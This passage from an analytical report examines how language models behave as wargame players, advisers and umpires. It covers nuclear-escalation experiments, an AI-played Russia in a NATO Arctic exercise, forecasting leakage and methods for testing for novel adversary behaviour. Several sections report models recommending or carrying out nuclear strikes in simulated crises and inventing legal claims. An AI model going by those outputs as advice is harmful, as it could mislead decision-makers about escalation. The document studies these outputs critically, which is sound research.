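In the first version, the two states carried out nuclear demonstrations but avoided war. The designers then gave Red new tactical nuclear weapons, and the players again avoided war, this time without demonstrations. In the third version, the designers told Red to resolve the dispute on its own terms, and the players used nuclear weapons.

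Each version had only a few runs, so chance could explain some of the contrast. According to the article, its game also differed from Payne's in two ways, the missing goals and the free-form moves, and nobody knows which one mattered. The third version still suggests that models don't need a menu of nuclear options to use nuclear weapons. The two peaceful versions should not be treated as the realistic ones, because a real adversary has goals and a Red without particular goals has little reason to fight.

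*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) describes a much larger experiment, which put single multiple-choice questions to eight American and Chinese models instead of having them play a game. Two specialists in international security wrote 151 scenarios, 76 of them about a crisis or conflict that might escalate. The team varied the country the model was advising and added sentences to some versions, which produced 9,514 prompts. Each model answered every prompt five times, giving about 380,000 answers.

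In the escalation scenarios, a model could recommend no escalation, a conventional threat, conventional force, a nuclear threat or nuclear use. Nuclear use made up less than 2 per cent of each model's answers, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 never recommended it. Nuclear threats were more common, at 8 to 22 per cent depending on the model.

GPT-5.2 took part in both experiments, and in Payne's it had crossed the line for tactical use in 64 per cent of its games. Some of the gap arises because Payne counted games and Jensen and colleagues counted answers. Payne's games lasted about 16 turns on average and had two players, so a typical game contained about 31 decisions. If each decision had a 2 per cent chance of nuclear use, independently of the rest, the chance of at least one use in a game would be

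1 − 0.98³¹ ≈ 0.47

Nearly half of all games would then include nuclear use, although the players avoided it in 98 per cent of their decisions. That share of games is still far below the adjusted figure of 81 per cent, so the difference in counting cannot explain the whole gap. In a sequence of moves, unlike in a single question, each side can respond to the other's escalation.

The models' advice also varied by country. On average, they recommended a nuclear threat or nuclear use in 31 per cent of answers when they advised North Korea, 20 per cent for Pakistan and 10 per cent for the United States. Some of this variation may be justified, because governments have different nuclear policies and Pakistan does threaten early use. The added sentences, which said that the state's survival was at stake and raised the option of a nuclear strike, had smaller effects. The largest was an increase of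 8 percentage points, for DeepSeek-V3.2.

The models often gave different answers to the same prompt. All five runs agreed on only 43 per cent of the escalation prompts, and on 24 per cent a model recommended a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. Gemini 3.1 Pro was the most consistent model but also recommended nuclear use most often, so a consistent model is not necessarily a restrained one. Repeating a prompt many times would reveal this variation, but not a bias that every run shares.

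Jensen and colleagues had no human answers to compare with the models'. They also asked the models to advise a government, and good advice may differ from what that government would do.

### Russia as an AI player

*Playing the Adversary* (Wolfe, 2026) describes the game that came closest to testing a model as a real adversary. George Mason University's National Security Institute ran it in November 2025. Fifteen defence attachés and senior officers from 12 NATO countries formed the Blue team, and an off-the-shelf model, which Wolfe calls ChatGPT 4.0, played Russia. The crisis began when a Russian drilling platform, with a naval escort, anchored near Svalbard in waters where Norway controls the economic rights.

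The model's prompt assigned weights to different parts of the Russian state, with the greatest weight on the Putin regime, and required a single national decision on each of five turns. A scoring rule penalised escalation according to the risk of NATO retaliation, Chinese disapproval and unrest at home. The person running the game checked the model's decisions for obvious errors but did not rewrite them.

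When Norway tried to board the platform, the model sent armed coast guard vessels to block the way and protested to the UN Security Council. It also banned exports of Arctic crude oil, released staged footage that made the boarding look like aggression, and ordered underwater operations that Russia could deny. The attachés recognised this mixture of pressure and deniability as typical of Russia. It also split them between those who wanted to keep pressing and those who feared losing the public argument.

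The attachés and four outside specialists on Russia found the model's decisions coherent but too measured. It never made a nuclear threat or took the kind of sudden, disproportionate step the specialists associated with the Kremlin. One specialist compared Russia's approach to a repeated game of chicken and saw little of that in the model's play. The model also raised the pressure step by step whatever NATO did, and some participants thought its behaviour looked predetermined.

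The model also played Russia as unusually efficient. It neatly coordinated military, economic and diplomatic action, without the supply failures, corruption and bad information that often hamper Russian operations. Human players had made a similar mistake in the wargame just before the invasion of Ukraine.

This was a single game with an older model, and no human team played Russia for comparison. The verdicts are also opinions about what seems Russian. Many experts on Russia misjudged its army in 2022, and a model that satisfied them completely could repeat their mistakes. Even so, the game provides better evidence of how well models play an adversary than the larger experiments do, because people who study Russia judged a model's attempt to act as Russia.

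### Why do models escalate or hold back?

Panda and Reddie attribute this to the training text, which contains much more about threats and resolve than about backing down. They add that officials often question the limits of nuclear threats in private discussions that probably never enter the training text. Some findings fit this explanation. When Jensen and colleagues reviewed a sample of written reasons, a quarter of those about China mentioned its policy of not using nuclear weapons first. They also cite a study by Touchent, in which some models recommended nuclear strikes far less often when they reasoned in Japanese than in English. Japanese writing about nuclear weapons may differ from English writing, though other differences between the languages could also explain the result.

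Other evidence is harder to reconcile with the explanation. Lamparth and colleagues cite historical research on the US military's early attempts to replace human players with computer models. The games became more "rational" but also included more nuclear use. Those programs did not learn from large collections of text, so something else must also be able to make a machine use nuclear weapons too readily. The George Mason specialists also described public nuclear threats as a Russian habit. If such rhetoric strongly shaped a model's behaviour, the model playing Russia should have made some threats, unless something in the game suppressed them.

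Wolfe, too, uses training text to explain why that model was so measured, on the grounds that a model that learns from a broad collection of writing tends to produce a reasoned consensus. Both explanations could be true, with deterrence theory shaping responses to some prompts and the tendency toward consensus shaping responses to others. But until someone can predict which influence a given prompt will bring out, training text can be used to explain almost any result after the fact.

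Another possible explanation is preference training, the later stage that teaches a model to give answers people rate highly. Payne suggests that this training gave GPT-5.2 a strong reluctance to escalate, which an approaching defeat could overcome. Consistent with this, GPT-5.2 kept describing its nuclear strikes as limited to military targets even at its most aggressive. Panda and Reddie present Payne's hypothesis as an explanation of how preference training produces escalation, but his paper links the training to restraint.

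Payne admits that he cannot prove this hypothesis from outside OpenAI. A better test would be to give one model the same crisis before and after preference training. The hypothesis also needs to explain why Claude and Gemini did not show the same reluctance as GPT-5.2.

Russia's caution in the George Mason game has a simpler explanation, which is that the prompt penalised escalation. Wolfe names the penalty as a likely cause, along with the training text. The prompt also gave weights to institutions but did not describe any leader's temper, fear of humiliation or taste for risk. It left out Russian military intelligence, which the report associates with aggressive covert operations. The rules allowed the weights to change during the game, but typically by only 0.1, too little to produce a different kind of behaviour. The institute did not run the game without the penalty, so nobody can say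 how much of the caution came from the model.

Goals and scoring may have had the opposite effect in Payne's games, by rewarding whoever escalated further. Jensen and colleagues ran a small test of the menu's influence. They gave all eight models 17 of the prompts again, adding a "None of the above" option that let a model write its own recommendation. The models used it in 40 of their 136 answers. In 28 of those cases, at least one reviewer thought the proposal was closest to the answer the model usually gave from the original menu. Of the other 12, eight moved towards restraint or cooperation and four towards more force. The menu therefore changed some answers, but not enough to suggest that it creates escalation by itself.

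Neither a model's training nor the game it plays can be the whole cause of its behavior. The set-up of the game clearly matters, since GPT-5.2 behaved so differently in Payne's two kinds of scenario. But models also differed from one another. In a scenario about keeping the trust of allies, GPT-5.2 played itself for 40 turns and never passed 125, while Claude and Gemini reached 850 in a game of 16 turns.

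To separate the effects of a goal, a menu and a penalty for escalation, a researcher could run one model with and without each, in all eight combinations. Fifty runs of each combination would take 400 games, which is manageable for software though a lot for human players.

### One correction would not repair both errors

Making an AI player less aggressive could help with Claude in Payne's games, but it would make the AI-played Russia in the George Mason study even more measured. It would also worsen GPT-5.2's play in games without a deadline, where its restraint encouraged opponents to keep pushing. A designer might still try this fix because reports of escalation have attracted the most attention.

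Errors in opposite directions can cancel out in an average. GPT-5.2's typical peak was 175 in games without deadlines and 900 in games with them, with a midpoint of about 540. If a real government would have peaked at 540 in both, the model would look accurate on average, even though it was about 360 points too low without deadlines and 360 too high with them. Subtracting 360 from every action would correct the games with deadlines but make the error in the others larger.

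The timing of escalation matters as well as its size. A designer could adjust the George Mason model to make as many nuclear threats as Russia does, but it could still make them at the wrong moments. The specialists wanted a Russia that might react violently to humiliation and pull back sharply when it met a credible force. Both changes depend on what Blue does. Wolfe therefore recommends larger changes of behaviour after specific events, and a profile of the leader that sets out what provokes him and how much risk he accepts.

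These changes would bring the model closer to the specialists' view of Russia but also make it more dependent on that view. If the Kremlin acted differently than it had in the past, a carefully written leader profile could mislead Blue, much as a coefficient from an old battle could.

### Do language models propose unfamiliar strategies?

The hope is that AI players will do something nobody expected. As an example, the War on the Rocks article cites a Star Trek episode in which the android Data plays a grandmaster and aims for an endless stalemate instead of a win. The example is fictional, and the article reports no comparable surprise from its own games.

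A sponsor might look for variety by asking several models. The answers collected by Jensen and colleagues suggest that this would help with some questions but not others. For each of the 28 possible pairs of the eight models, they tested whether the two models answered differently.

| Subject | Pairs of models that differed significantly | Prompts on which all five runs of a model agreed |
|---|---|---|
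| Nuclear escalation | 27 of 28 | 43% |
| Arms control | 10 of 28 | 65% |
| Intervening against another state's nuclear programme | 5 of 28 | 63% |
| Whether to build nuclear weapons | 0 of 28 | 99% |

When asked about building nuclear weapons, each of the eight models advised against it in at least 99 per cent of its answers. This may be good advice, but nine states have nuclear weapons. An analyst who consulted all eight models would have seen almost no sign that a government might decide to build them, and could easily have mistaken the models' agreement for strong evidence.

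The models disagreed much more about escalation, but they did so by choosing among the same five options at different rates rather than inventing new ones. DeepSeek and GLM gave the most similar answers on escalation but were far apart on arms control, so a sponsor couldn't assume that a panel of models with varied answers on one subject would also vary on another.

When models wrote their own recommendations, most combined options from the menu or attached conditions to them, such as diplomacy backed by pressure. In arms control, the models rejected the menu in 14 of 24 answers, and all 14 proposed the same sensible idea that the menu had left out, some form of conditional cooperation. The sample was small, and the prompts didn't ask for surprising recommendations. A prompt that asked for ten unusual plans might produce more variety.

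The George Mason model did better at combining familiar actions. It mixed legal claims, staged footage and deniable operations, which gave the attachés problems they found hard to agree on. In the terms used for combat models, this was a partly new combination of known actions. The attachés also found it recognisably Russian, which makes it useful for practice but gives reason to doubt that the strategy was unprecedented. At one point the model also proposed a UN conference on the Arctic environment, which seemed unconnected to anything Russia was trying to achieve.

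GPT-5.2's late nuclear strikes surprised its opponents, but it chose them from the same list of actions that every player had. Payne suggests that the model may have exploited its reputation for restraint, but leaves open whether it did so deliberately. In the game that ended on turn 19, its stated reasons were losing territory and running out of time, which are weak evidence for a plan that began 18 turns earlier.

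A new idea from a language model can also be a mistake. In the Arctic game, the model declared a "Scientific Safety Zone" around the platform and cited a 1974 convention on safety at sea. The Latvian attaché pointed out that the convention does not provide for such zones. The model also offered Poland better terms for Russian liquefied natural gas, which Russia does not export to Poland.

Wolfe lists both the safety zone and the gas offer as factual errors, but they affect the game differently. Although the safety zone had no basis in law, a real Russian government could make a false legal claim to gain time, much as Red could announce a minefield that did not exist. An umpire who struck out the zone for that reason would remove a plausible bluff. Letting the gas offer stand, however, would give Russia leverage over Poland that it did not have.

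## How can a wargaming system be tested against behaviour missing from its data?

Testers have to supply the behaviour that a system's data lack. They can try wide ranges of numbers, use a war the system did not learn from, have people play Red, or change the wording and rules of a game. Each method has different gaps, so a system can pass one test and fail another.

### Scenario discovery

The sensitivity analysis of the strait changed one number, the share of missiles that get through. In scenario discovery, the analyst varies many numbers at once and looks for a short description of the cases in which the plan fails.

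1. List the uncertain inputs and give each a range, including values outside the historical record.
2. Run the model hundreds or thousands of times, with combinations spread across the ranges.
3. Mark each run in which the plan fails, using a rule fixed in advance.
4. Search for a few conditions that most of the failing runs meet and few of the others do.
5. Repeat the search on random samples of the runs to see whether the same conditions come back.

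The conditions in step 4 mark out a region of the possible inputs. Its coverage is the share of all failing runs that fall inside it, and its density is the share of the runs inside it that fail.

Suppose Red has between 400 and 800 missiles, between 5 and 20 per cent of them get through, and shipowners still stop sailing after 80 hits. If the analyst spreads 1,000 runs evenly over these ranges, the strait closes in about 409 runs. The table compares two regions the analyst might choose.

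| Region | Runs inside | Failures inside | Coverage | Density |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Over 550 missiles, and over 13% get through | 292 | 284 | 69% | 97% |
| Over 450 missiles, and over 12% get through | 467 | 376 | 92% | 81% |

Blue nearly always fails in the smaller region, but almost a third of the failures lie outside it. The larger region contains most of the failures, but also 91 runs in which the strait stays open. A commander deciding whether to cancel a convoy might prefer the smaller region, while a planner deciding how many escorts to buy might prefer the larger one.

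With more inputs, analysts usually search with an algorithm called PRIM. It starts with a region that contains every run, shaves a thin slice off whichever side leaves the highest density, and repeats. EMA Workbench's *Performing Scenario Discovery in Python*, a software tutorial, applies it to data from a 2010 study of energy policy by Bryant and Lempert, in which 89 of 882 runs were cases of interest. PRIM found a region defined by three conditions: scarce biomass, a high backstop price for it, and demand that responds little to price. The region contained 95 runs, of which 68 were of interest, so its coverage was 76 per cent and its density 72 per cent. The other 21 cases were scattered among the remaining 787 runs, where the algorithm found no second region that met its standard, so an analyst who reported only the three conditions would have left those cases out.

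RAND's *Defense Resource Planning Under Uncertainty* (2016) used robust decision making, a broader method that includes scenario discovery, to choose a stock of air-launched weapons. Analysts tested each mix of weapons against many thousands of simulated 20-year series of campaigns. The mix that held up best depended partly on the rules for restocking after each campaign. RAND's *Air Force Capability Development Planning* lists scenario discovery as the third step of robust decision making, after framing the decision and generating cases and before weighing trade-offs. According to RAND's *Making Good Decisions Without Predictions*, the clusters of cases in which a plan fails can also suggest a better plan, which analysts then put through the same runs.

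Large simulations make the second step slow. *Improving U.S. Navy Campaign Analyses with Big Data* describes the navy's use of STORM, a simulation that informs its budget. Campaign simulations can have as many as 100,000 input factors, and one run of a large STORM scenario can take hours. Analysts can use designed experiments, which choose combinations of inputs so that far fewer runs are needed to separate their effects. While a team is building a scenario, runs often drift into states that nobody expected, and the analysts have to find out why. The cause may be chance, bad data, a typing error or rules that give a simulated commander too few options. Runs limited by such rules are worth keeping because they show where the model lacks an action that a real commander would want.

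An analyst who thinks of a trick, such as the false minefield, can add it as an on-or-off input, and the search will then combine it with the other inputs. Software can also generate new designs, as in *Using an Evolutionary Algorithm to Anticipate Military Technological Surprises* (Rowe and Skalnes, 2019), which evolved imaginary vehicles from ten properties, such as weight, material and shape, that could combine in more than a million ways. The program favoured designs that were rare, cheap, effective and unlike those it had already evaluated. The top design in one run was a steel plate in space with a mass of 10 kilograms and a volume of 125 cubic metres, which makes it less dense than air.

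Rowe and Skalnes offer the program as a prompt for planners, who would discard such results. The larger limit is the program's list of ten properties. One of their examples of surprise is the 2000 attack on the destroyer USS *Cole*, in which the attackers used a small boat and an improvised bomb. The program could have proposed the boat but not the bomb, because its list did not include explosives.

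### Testing on a war the model has not seen

An analyst can also fit a model to some wars and score it on another. The analyst picks the test war before fitting anything, freezes the coefficients and writes down the predictions before looking at the losses. Within a single battle such as Kursk, holding out a whole phase is a harder test than holding out random days, because the model will have learned from the days on either side of each random day, when the armies were mostly doing the same things. The earlier rough check held out the Soviet counterattack and predicted it from the week of defence.

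Testing a system on a war held out from its data can reveal any kind of new behaviour that occurs in that war. A bad score shows that something changed between the wars, but it doesn't identify what. The system may also score well only because the two wars were similar.

The test fails for language models, because accounts of almost every past war are in their training text. A model that "predicts" in 2026 that Kyiv would hold out in 2022 may be repeating what it learned. Researchers who evaluate language models as forecasters call this leakage. *All Leaks Count, Some Count More* (2026) reports that instructing a model to ignore everything after a certain date does not work, because models cannot reliably identify which information is too recent. It proposes software that splits a model's reasoning into separate claims, dates each one and lets only the verified claims count towards the forecast.

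Leakage can also come from the test's design. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a question from 2021 about whether Queen Elizabeth would live to 100. She would have turned 100 in 2026, so the question could be scored by 2025 only if the answer was no. At least 10 per cent of the questions in one published dataset had a similar flaw. Date-limited searches can also leak later knowledge. When Paleka, Goel and colleagues searched for "wuhan" and allowed only pages from before December 2018, the results prominently featured the Wuhan Institute of Virology, which became internationally famous only later. Similarly, an analyst using a current search engine to prepare a briefing for January 2022 might find Hostomel airport near the top of the results because Russian troops landed there that February.

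Paleka and colleagues also point out that questions written from news reports favour things that happened. A test of only wars has an extreme form of this bias. A Red that always attacks would score well because the test leaves out crises that ended without war.

One common check compares a model's scores on events before and after its training cutoff, the date at which its training text is supposed to end. If the model does much better on the earlier events, the evaluator suspects that answers leaked into the training text. Zhang and Stadie (2026), in *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting*, applied this check to five leading models, using only questions settled at least 30 days after each model's cutoff. None of the answers could have leaked, yet four of the five models failed because they had fresher background knowledge about the period of the earlier questions and did better on them. Zhang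 and Stadie prove that scores alone cannot distinguish this legitimate knowledge from leaked answers, however many questions the evaluator asks.

If leaked text pulls forecasts halfway towards the truth, it inflates scores most on outcomes that surprised people, and a test for unfamiliar behaviour consists largely of such outcomes. Suppose a forecast made without leaked text gives an event a 20 per cent chance, and the event happens. The usual penalty, the Brier score, is the squared distance from the truth, or (1 − 0.2)² = 0.64. If a leak moves the forecast to 60 per cent, the penalty falls by three-quarters, to 0.16. Had the original forecast been 90 per cent, the penalty would have been only 0.01, so a leak could hardly have improved it.

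Zhang and Stadie propose two ways to measure the effect of leakage. The first is to look for a sudden jump in error at the training cutoff, since leaked answers stop there while background knowledge fades gradually. The second is to compare the model with another whose training ended before any of the events. Suppose the tested model's average penalty rises from 0.14 before its cutoff to 0.20 after it, while the comparison model's rises from 0.19 to 0.21 on the same questions. The comparison model's rise of 0.02 cannot come from leakage, but the remaining 0.04 of the tested model's rise probably does, so without leakage its penalty before the cutoff would have been about 0.18. This method works only if the two models' knowledge ages in the same way. Among the leading models they examined, they found one clear sign of leakage at a cutoff, and no significant leakage at the cutoffs they tested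 for the five models with suspicious gaps.

Both methods need many dated questions, and only a few wars end near any model's cutoff. A sponsor could instead ask hundreds of small questions, such as whether a government will call up reserves by a given day. Paleka and colleagues recommend treating a model's release date as the limit of its knowledge, because stated cutoffs are unreliable. The safest test is to record a model's forecasts about a live crisis and wait to see what happens. This can take months or years, and by then the sponsor may be using a different model.

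### Human red teams

People can supply actions that no list contains, but only if the rules let them. Millennium Challenge 2002 showed how easily a sponsor can lose an unwelcome result after a free-playing Red has produced it. A red team therefore needs rules about its records as well as its moves:

1. The sponsor chooses players who have no stake in Blue's plan and includes some who know the adversary's language and history.
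2. The players receive Red's goals, forces and supplies, but no menu of moves.
3. Before each turn, they write down the move, how it would work and what they expect it to achieve.
4. The umpire may reject a move only because Red lacks the means to make it, and must record the reason.
5. If the sponsor restarts the game, the first result stays in the final report, next to any limits placed on Red afterwards.
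6. Someone outside the organisation that owns the plan keeps the record.

The wargaming handbooks that Epstein reviews contain several similar rules. CNA, an American research organisation, found in 2004 that umpires sometimes break a game's rules because they lose track of their own assumptions, and advised them to record the main assumptions behind each ruling. Under a 2023 handbook from the UK Ministry of Defence, umpires should give reasons and a level of confidence for their rulings, and a red team should challenge those rulings. The players' reasons are especially worth recording when a tactic is new. For example, a later analyst would learn little from "Red announced a minefield" unless the record also explained why Red thought shipowners would believe the announcement.

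A red team is slow and costly, and its members have habits in common, as the American students who played Japan did. A sponsor can reduce the effect of shared habits by using several small teams that never meet. The sponsor should also count the moves that the umpire or the software rejected. If the system could not process 15 of a team's 40 moves, the test covers only the other 25.

### Changing the prompt, the goal and the vendor

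When a language model plays Red, the wording of its instructions may determine what the game appears to show. *Auditing Game-Theoretic Measures of Strategic Reasoning in LLMs* (2026) tested this by presenting a bluffing game as a story about claims and challenges, a formal account of the rules, or a bare list of payoffs, with the same incentives each time. Two small models, GPT-4o-mini and Claude Haiku, each played 10 games under each description. The wording greatly changed how often the models bluffed, and it affected the two differently. A sponsor who compared them under only one description would have learned little about which bluffs more in general.

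The first version of that paper reported that bluffing fell to zero under some of the new wordings, but this result came from a mistake in the analysis. The second version corrected it using the raw game records. Anyone running such a test should keep every transcript, because summary figures can hide such errors.

Some conclusions hold across models better than others. In *Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs* (2026), four models differed greatly in how often they went to war. All four went to war more often in a multipolar setting, one with several rival powers, but the increase was 5 percentage points for GPT-5, 10 for Gemini, 20 for GPT-5 Mini and 30 for Sonnet. The main results also held when any one model was left out of the analysis. A user could reasonably report the direction of the effect in these games but not its size.

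To test the system, the sponsor writes several briefings that specialists agree describe the same situation, and combines them with different goals, different menus of actions, and models from at least two vendors. If a finding appears under only one wording, the wording probably caused it.

Even then, all the models may leave out the same action. The eight models that advised against building nuclear weapons in almost every answer would have passed any test of agreement. Human players provide a partial check if they receive the same briefings and write their own moves. The analyst can list every distinct move the people made and count those that never appeared in an AI run. If the people made 50 distinct moves and 12 never appeared in 1,000 AI games, those 12 are a direct sample of the moves this Red leaves out, and they may matter more than any difference in average aggression.

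### Does the umpire give an unusual move a fair hearing?

A new tactic has no effect on a game if the umpire dismisses it. Rulings can also shift the odds, as in Epstein's example of a player who claims a 60 per cent chance of success. Under the rulebook, which also gives credit for arguments in the action's favour, the player needs a 7 or better on a 20-sided die, a 70 per cent chance. An AI judge that sets the odds by itself requires a 12 or better, a 45 per cent chance.

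Epstein's experiment cannot show whether judges treat unusual actions worse than familiar ones. He has proposed a test of this for AI judges that mark answers to clinical questions, but has not run it. He would plant legitimate actions that the marking guide does not list, and make the guide more specific in three stages. He expects from wargaming experience that as the guide became more detailed, the judges would agree with one another more but recognise fewer of the planted actions. If he is right, a sponsor who chooses an umpire for its consistency may get one that is poor at recognising unexpected actions.

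For a wargame, the sponsor could write pairs of moves that use similar means, one familiar and one unusual. Red might block a channel by sinking an old freighter in it, or by stringing fishing nets across it to foul ships' propellers. Specialists who have not seen the AI judge's rulings first estimate each move's chance of success, and the sponsor keeps only the pairs they rate about equally. The sponsor then adds some impossible moves, shuffles the list and has the AI judge rule on each move many times. If the familiar moves succeed 60 per cent of the time on average and the unusual ones 40 per cent, the judge is penalising unfamiliarity. If the impossible moves also succeed 40 per cent of the time, the judge is not distinguishing unusual moves from impossible ones, and making it more lenient would let more of both succeed.

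Repeating an AI judge's rulings matters because a game's lesson about a new tactic often depends on a single ruling. In the exercise Epstein studied, one published finding rested on 190 rulings and held in the first run of every AI judge. Another rested on 15 rulings and changed whenever he reran a judge, which he did for four judge set-ups.

Neither reported confidence nor disagreement among the judges on Epstein's panel gave much warning of when the AI should pass a move to a human umpire. The judges could answer "not sure" when their confidence in a ruling was below 0.4, but none did so in 1,511 rulings, and the lowest confidence any of them reported was 0.56. The panel departed from the rulebook's outcome in 9.1 per cent of cases when its members were close together and 10.5 per cent when they were far apart, a difference too small to be useful.

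### Alarms for unfamiliar situations

A system's own confidence can be unreliable, so designers may add a separate detector for unfamiliar situations. One simple kind stores the situations from training and measures how far each new one is from the nearest of them. If the distance exceeds a set limit, the detector raises an alarm and a person takes over. Another kind compares the model's predictions with what happened.

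DARPA's SAIL-ON programme, announced in 2019, funded research on AI that can notice and adapt to changes in the rules of its world, and used games such as Monopoly as test cases. A board game suits this research because the tester knows exactly when a rule changed and can score every alarm the system raises as right or wrong. A staff officer has no record of changes to check an alarm against, and an enemy may introduce a change gradually to avoid triggering an alarm.

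Some of the three kinds of novelty are harder to detect than others. If Red's units are twice as far apart as in any recorded battle, a detector that measures spacing will flag it at once. When Red splits Blue's force at a bridge, the spacing, weapons and numbers can all be normal, so the detector needs to measure the combination. A detector that receives no data about lorries cannot detect a raid on them. One that compares Red's losses with the forecast would react once Blue's tanks had stopped and Red's losses had fallen below the forecast, but by then the raid would have worked.

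Such a detector would have a better chance in the earlier example of scattered tanks. By the time Red had lost a quarter of its units, each Blue unit would be destroying a quarter fewer targets an hour than the model predicted. That shortfall is large enough for Blue to detect if it can count the wrecks, and Blue might detect it early enough for a commander to change the plan.

False alarms limit all such systems. Suppose a campaign involves 1,000 decisions, 10 of them in new situations, and a detector catches 80 per cent of those 10 but also flags 5 per cent of the rest. It will raise about 58 alarms, of which 8 are real. Staff who have to investigate about seven alarms to find one real surprise may soon stop investigating, so a test should measure how people respond to the alarms as well as how often the alarms are right.

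### Why experts may mark down a real innovation

When a game's results can't be compared with a real outcome, sponsors often ask experts whether the game looked realistic. The navy's analysts have little choice but to do this with STORM, because nobody can check its results against a future war. Its scenarios must also be acceptable to many organisations, and its simulated commanders must make decisions that real commanders plausibly would.

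*Strategic Doctrine Language Models (sdLM)* (2026), a preprint about models specialised in military strategy, applies this practice to AI. Forty-seven experts rated the plausibility of 100 generated wargame scenarios at an average of 8.1 out of 10. Conflicts between great powers scored highest, at 8.3, and asymmetric warfare, in which a weaker side avoids the enemy's strengths, scored lowest, at 7.9. The paper claims that every type beat the target of 8.0, but asymmetric warfare fell below it. The gap between types is too small to show that the experts disliked unfamiliar tactics, and the study was not designed to test this.

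Expert scoring could favour a Red that never innovates over one that copies the real adversary perfectly. Suppose the adversary does something familiar nine times in ten and something new the tenth time. Experts give familiar moves 8 out of 10 and new ones 4, because the new ones don't match anything they have seen. The perfect copy then averages 7.6, while the Red that never innovates averages 8. If the developers keep whichever version scores best and repeat this over several rounds, they will gradually remove the behaviour that the sponsor most needs to see.

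Expert ratings can favour familiar behaviour over new behaviour. In 1935, an American officer would have had good reason to give a low mark to a Red side that deliberately crashed its aircraft into ships. The attachés in the George Mason game likewise praised the AI-played Russia for moves they recognised. Epstein quotes a MORS working group's description of the opposite of a valid game, one that "appears valid and deceives the decision maker".

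Expert judgement is still useful, because most strange moves by an AI are mistakes, like the offer of Russian gas to Poland. Sponsors can learn more from experts by asking separately whether Red has the means to make a move, whether the move would help Red, and whether Red has behaved this way before. A move that is feasible and helpful but unprecedented is a candidate surprise, which a single realism score would hide. Sponsors can also test the experts by mixing in disguised versions of real actions that surprised people at the time. If the experts rate those as unrealistic, a high score from them is weak evidence that a system would handle the next surprise well. Experts may recognise famous cases despite the disguise, so obscure ones are better.

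### Matching the test to the novelty

The table sets these methods, and the trained exploiters used against Go programs, against the three kinds of novelty.

| Method | Known action, unfamiliar strength | Known action, unfamiliar use or combination | Action the model cannot represent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scenario discovery | Finds it if the ranges are wide enough | Finds combinations of listed inputs | Misses it |
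| Held-out war | Shows an error if that war contained it | Shows an error if that war contained it | Shows an error but not the cause |
| Trained exploiter | Finds it within the simulator's limits | Often finds it | Misses it |
| Human red team | May find it, but tries few values | Often finds it | Can propose it, though a person may have to rule on it |
| Varied prompts, goals, menus and vendors | Shows whether results depend on the set-up | Finds it if some model proposes it | Possible with free-form moves, but misses gaps that all models share |
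| Paired moves for the umpire | Shows whether rulings allow for it | Shows whether the umpire accepts it once someone proposes it | Shows whether a free umpire accepts it once someone proposes it |
| Novelty detector | Detects it if it measures the right quantity | May miss it when each part looks normal | Detects only its effects, often late |
| Realism ratings | May mark it down | May mark it down | Most likely to mark it down |

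## When does a simulation explore options, and when does it predict?

A wargaming system can pass all of these tests and still be unable to forecast a war. How much that matters depends on what its users claim to have learned from it. Steven Bankes's *Exploratory Modeling for Policy Analysis* (RAND, 1993) separates two uses of a model that people often confuse. Modellers who want to predict gather what they know about a system into one model. Bankes calls this "consolidative" modelling, and the model then serves as a surrogate for the real system (Uncertain Futures, *Exploratory modelling*, online guide). In exploratory modelling, analysts run computational experiments to help them reason about a system they cannot predict. Each run shows what follows from one set of assumptions.

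Bankes (1992), in *Exploratory Modeling and the Use of Simulation for Policy Analysis*, argued that computer models often disappointed policymakers because analysts could not check the predictions by experiment. Some critics blamed the models' size and others the software, but engineers had built very large models of airflow and nuclear explosions with fairly primitive tools. Those models worked extremely well, which Bankes attributed to engineers being able to test their predictions. Nobody can stage a third world war several times to check a combat model, and analysts would have to guess how the war began. They can test parts of the model, such as a missile's range, but he thought this left too much uncertainty for detailed prediction.

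When users cannot check a model's predictions, they tend to judge it by how much it includes, so its builders keep adding detail. Bankes called the belief that more detail brings more accuracy "false reductionism", and it is still tempting. *Rethinking Wargame Design and Analysis in the Modern Age* (Compton, Sampson and Mroszczyk) describes Global 21, a US Naval War College game with over 700 participants, and credits its advanced simulation with more "fidelity and accuracy" in combat results. One new set of tools helped to decide whether forces found and tracked certain ships. Trials at sea can check some of the assumptions about finding and tracking ships, but they cannot check where an enemy admiral would send them.

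### What evidence does each use require?

A model that cannot predict can still support an argument. The table applies Bankes's reasoning to the strait.

| Claim | Evidence it requires |
|---|---|
| The strait will stay open | A record of accurate forecasts in similar crises, made before anyone knew the outcomes |
| A false minefield could close the strait | One believable model in which specialists can inspect every step |
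| The strait closes if more than about 13 per cent of missiles get through | A believable model, wide ranges for its other inputs, and a comparison with different models |
| One plan does worse than another whatever Red does | Cases that include everything likely to favour the worse plan |

Only the claim in the top row needs a forecasting record. The minefield claim needs just one believable case, which would refute the view that a bluff could never work but would not show that the bluff is likely.

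Bankes compares the computer to a blackboard, which helps people work through details they cannot hold in their heads but does not make their argument more believable. In exploratory work, he writes, "the argument is the central result". Sensitivity analysis, which modellers often treat as a chore to be done last, becomes the main product.

Exploration also has a weakness, which Bankes acknowledges. No analyst can run every plausible model, so someone has to choose which cases to examine. A sponsor who dislikes a result can leave out the cases that produce it, even in a study labeled exploratory.

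### The base of sand

In *The Base of Sand Problem*, Davis and Blumenthal (1991) warned the US Department of Defense that it was coming to depend on combat models that had too little data or theory to support them. The warning grew out of a December 1989 workshop whose members had all built and used military models. They thought the department was too excited about faster computers and networked games, and not interested enough in whether the models were right.

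The paper describes several ways of misjudging an adversary. Large war games limited Soviet units to attack speeds Western officers found acceptable, although Soviet planners aimed for faster ones. In November 1990, when the United States was considering an offensive against Iraqi forces in Kuwait, most analysts' combat models dealt almost entirely with American and allied defence. Some military organisations wanted a new model to give the same answers as the old one, only faster, which would preserve any mistake in the old one.

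In 1989 NATO's leaders wanted to know how far they could cut their forces before they had too few to cover the front. Analysts' estimates of this minimum ran from 15 to 45 divisions, and those who presented them did not at first mention the uncertainty or the disagreement. Such estimates are nearly worthless as predictions. In an exploratory study, analysts could still have examined which assumptions led to 15 divisions and which to 45, and whether NATO could test any of them.

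Davis and Blumenthal also explain why a model can account for past battles without predicting the next one. The raw ratio of the two sides' forces had shown no relationship to who won. A model that adjusted for terrain, preparation and fighting quality could explain the results, but planners may not know some of those values until the battle is over.

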